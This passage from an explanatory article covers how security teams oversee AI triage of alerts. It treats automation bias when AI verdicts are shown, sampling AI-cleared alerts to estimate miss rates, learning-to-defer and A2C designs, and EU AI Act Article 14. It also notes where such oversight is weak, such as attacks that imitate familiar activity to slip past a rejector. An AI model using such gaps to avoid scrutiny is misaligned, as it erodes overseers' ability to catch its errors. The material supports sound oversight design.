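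- *Review them with verdicts hidden.* Analysts miss 17% of the 24, or 4, for a total of about 16. They raise false alarms on 35% of the harmless emails, or 300. At 2.4 minutes each, the 880 emails take about 35 hours.

| Policy for cleared emails | Attacks missed | False alarms | Total analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close them all | 36 | 13 | 5 |
| Review, verdicts shown | 23 | 133 | 32 |
| Review, verdicts hidden | 16 | 313 | 40 |

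On these figures, analysts who saw the AI's benign verdicts would still catch 13 of the 24 attacks it had cleared, so Bono is wrong that review adds little. Each of these attacks would take about two hours to find, compared with less than four minutes for each attack among the flagged emails. Those two hours are worth spending if the email would have led to a stolen password, but hard to justify if the recipient had already recognised it as a scam.

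Hiding the AI's verdicts would help analysts catch seven more attacks, but it would add about nine hours of reading and 180 false alarms. If each false alarm took someone ten minutes to resolve, that would add another 30 hours, more than three times the extra reading time.

### Where the calculation could go wrong

The result depends mainly on whether the trial's error rates carry over to a set of emails with few attacks. The control group, whose miss rate the third policy uses, worked through queues in which 20% of the emails were malicious, compared with only 2.7% of the 880 cleared emails. People searching for rare targets tend to miss a larger share of them, and checking 880 emails is far more tiring than checking 25. If analysts missed 70% of the wrongly cleared attacks with verdicts shown and 34% with verdicts hidden, the totals would rise to about 28 and 20 respectively, so review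 would still prevent some misses, but fewer.

An agent's real misses may also be harder for people to recognise than the errors planted in the trial.

Under the third policy, analysts would soon take a missing verdict to mean "benign". The SOC could also hide the verdicts on flagged emails, but analysts missed 18% of those without verdicts, compared with 12% with them. The total would then be about 21 misses, hardly better than the 23 with all verdicts shown. To get the full benefit of hiding verdicts, the SOC would need to keep reviewers from knowing which emails the AI had cleared.

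Analysts who review flagged emails also dismiss some real attacks. If the SOC accepted every malicious verdict and closed everything else, it would miss 24 attacks and raise 24 false alarms without using any analyst time. The policy that takes 32 hours misses only slightly fewer. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) shows the same effect in a model of alert handling. As analysts go from reviewing 12% of alerts to all of them, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%. The model assumes that analysts recognise 90% of real attacks, so the more alerts they review, the more attacks they wrongly dismiss. A SOC that wants to reduce misses might therefore require a second opinion before anyone overrules a malicious verdict.

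When attacks are rare, the case for automatic closure becomes much stronger. Write *t* for the time needed to review one cleared alert, *q* for the share of cleared alerts that are attacks and *h* for the share of those attacks that analysts recognise. Then

time per attack caught = *t* / (*q* × *h*)

For the emails with verdicts shown, *t* is 1.8 minutes, *q* is 2.7% and *h* is 54%, which gives about two hours per attack caught. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, only one of the 9,891 cleared alerts was an attack. With the same *t* and *h*, analysts would need 297 hours to read them all and would have a 54% chance of recognising the attack, which works out at about 550 hours per attack caught. Hardly any SOC has that much analyst time to spare. The choice therefore depends heavily on *q*, which a SOC does not know unless it checks some of the cleared alerts.

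### How random samples reveal the AI's miss rate

A SOC can estimate how many attacks the AI wrongly clears without reading every cleared alert:

1. A program picks a random sample of the cleared alerts.
2. It mixes in some flagged alerts and removes all the verdicts, so reviewers can't tell which are which.
3. Analysts investigate the alerts and record their own verdicts.
4. A senior analyst thoroughly checks every sampled alert that they call malicious or uncertain, and a few of the others.

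If the AI cleared *N* alerts and the sample of *n* cleared alerts contains *k* attacks, the estimated number of missed attacks is

*M* = *N* × *k* / *n*

With *C* standing for the number of real attacks among the flagged alerts,

miss rate = *M* / (*M* + *C*)

The share of cleared alerts that are attacks nearly always looks better than the miss rate. For AIDA, the share was 0.7% and the miss rate was 3.1%.

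Suppose the SOC receives 10,000 reported emails in a month, with the same mix as before. The AI clears 8,800 and flags 1,200, of which 960 are real attacks. A random sample of 500 cleared emails contains 14 attacks, which suggests that the AI missed about 246 attacks in total (8,800 × 14 / 500), or 20% of all attacks. Because of sampling error, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 30%. A sample of this size is still enough to show that the AI misses a substantial share of attacks, and the first review takes 20 hours at 2.4 minutes per email.

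The fourth step matters because reviewers make mistakes. At the control group's error rates, they would wrongly flag about 170 of the 486 harmless emails in the sample and miss two or three of the 14 real attacks. Anyone who took their verdicts at face value would conclude that more than a third of cleared emails were attacks. The senior analyst can remove the false alarms, but attacks that fool both the AI and the reviewers will mostly go uncounted, so the estimated miss rate will tend to be too low.

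Rare attacks require far larger samples. If a random sample of *n* cleared alerts contains no attacks, the SOC can be 95% confident only that attacks make up less than about 3/*n* of all cleared alerts. For example, if reviewers find no attacks in a random sample of 300 from the 9,891 cleared alerts, up to about 1% of the cleared alerts, or 99, could still be attacks. The tool caught only nine attacks, so it could be missing more than 90% of all attacks.

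If one cleared alert in 9,891 is an attack, reviewers would need to read about 30,000 cleared alerts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one attack. At 2.4 minutes each, that would take 1,200 hours. To estimate the miss rate with any precision, they would need to find perhaps 15 attacks, which means reading about 150,000 alerts.

A SOC can get more from a small sample by dividing the cleared alerts into groups and checking a larger share of the more dangerous groups. Suppose 400 of the 9,891 alerts involve critical systems or powerful accounts. Reviewing all 400 takes 16 hours and, if the asset list is correct, includes alert 5. A random sample of 400 from all the cleared alerts would have a 4% chance of including it. To estimate the total number of missed attacks, the SOC applies the formula for *M* to each group and adds the results.

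Calculating miss rates for separate groups of alerts also reveals weaknesses that an overall rate hides. In the test by Begimher and colleagues, Amazon's agent missed 2.9% of attacks overall, but the rate was 0.7% for attacks that involved password guessing and 6.0% for those that exploited faulty settings.

The SOC can also run simulated attacks and count how many the AI catches. If it catches 90 of 100, its true recall for attacks of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. This method needs far fewer alerts than a random sample, but it tests only attacks that someone thought to simulate. The SOC needs to repeat both kinds of check after a new version of the AI or a major change in the organisation, because the old results may no longer apply.

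### Letting a model choose which alerts people see

Some researchers train a model to decide which alerts to pass to people, an approach called learning to defer. Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, developed a version called L2DHF that keeps learning from analysts' answers. It works as follows:

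1. Four classifiers together give each alert a priority, from "normal" to "critical".
2. If the alert matches one that an analyst has already checked, the system reuses the analyst's priority.
3. For the other alerts, a second model either accepts the classifiers' priority or defers the alert to an analyst.
4. The analyst confirms or corrects the priority. The second model uses her answer to learn which alerts are worth deferring.

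The researchers simulated 12 weeks of work on two public sets of network records, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017, with about 400 alerts an hour. One simulated analyst could spend 48 minutes of each hour reviewing alerts and needed 4.5 minutes for each critical one. For comparison, the researchers used a fixed rule that deferred an alert whenever fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed.

| Accuracy on critical alerts | UNSW-NB15 | CICIDS2017 |
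|---|---|---|
| Classifiers alone | 84% | 62% |
| Fixed deferral rule | 86% | 60% |
| L2DHF, alerts it had time to process | 98% | 100% |
| L2DHF, all critical alerts | 98% | 86% |

The last row includes the alerts that L2DHF did not reach, which kept the priority the classifiers had given them. On CICIDS2017, the system processed only 10% of all alerts and 63% of the critical ones before the analyst's time ran out. The improvement is still large. On UNSW-NB15, Jalalvand and colleagues also report 37% fewer deferrals than with the fixed rule.

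But the evaluation used the datasets' correct labels in place of a human analyst's answers, so it did not test the effect of analysts' mistakes or of the classifiers' priority on their judgement. A real analyst's mistakes would feed back into the model, as they do in AACT, and each wrong answer would become the stored priority for every matching alert. A SOC that trains such a system should therefore collect at least some of its feedback from analysts who have not seen the AI's priority.

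L2DHF also processes the alerts with the highest predicted priority first, so those classified as "normal" wait longest. On CICIDS2017, it processed only 3% of the alerts that really were normal. L2DHF may therefore help a SOC choose among alerts that already look suspicious, but the test provides little evidence about finding attacks that an AI has confidently cleared.

### Automated, assisted and joint handling

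A framework called A2C divides the work in a similar way, but adds a stage for alerts that neither the AI nor the analyst understands. Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2024), in *A2C*, describe three modes:

- *Automated:* a program called the rejector checks whether an alert resembles those the AI learned from. If it does, the AI handles it alone.
- *Augmented:* if the alert looks unfamiliar, the rejector passes it to an analyst with an explanation and the AI's tentative answer.
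- *Collaborative:* if the analyst can't decide either, she and an AI assistant investigate together, with each suggesting what to look at next.

In a test by Tariq and colleagues on KDDCup99, an old public set of network records, the AI alone scored 33%. Passing unfamiliar records to a simulated expert raised the score to 35%, and adding collaboration raised it to as much as 96%. These figures mostly reflect the test's setup. About two thirds of the records were of attack types absent from the AI's training data, and the simulated expert could identify few of those. The researchers assumed that collaboration would solve 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the remaining cases. The records were also all attacks, so the test could not measure how often the AI would wrongly close one as harmless.

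In a smaller experiment, copies of GPT-4 played the analysts and the assistant. Their best score on seven unfamiliar types of attack was 85.7%, equivalent to six out of seven. CSIRO, the Australian research agency where the framework's developers work, describes another of their articles on A2C as a "vision paper" on its page *CINTEL for Cybersecurity*, and that is also a fair description of the evidence so far.

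The framework's rule for unfamiliar alerts is sensible, but an attacker who imitates familiar activity may never trigger it. Alert 5 looks like a nightly backup, so the rejector would probably leave it to the AI. Random sampling avoids this weakness because it selects alerts regardless of whether a model flags them as doubtful.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design and supply "high-risk" AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias. It mentions in particular systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output. The article does not require people to review every benign verdict or form their own view first.

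Tools used solely for cybersecurity generally fall outside these duties. The Act's high-risk categories include safety components of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. But according to recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recitals are part of the Act's explanatory introduction, and they guide its interpretation but are not binding.

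A security product could still be high-risk because of another intended use. One high-risk category covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, so software that scores employees as possible insider threats might qualify. For an ordinary alert-triage tool, Article 14 leaves the SOC free to decide how many cleared alerts its analysts check.
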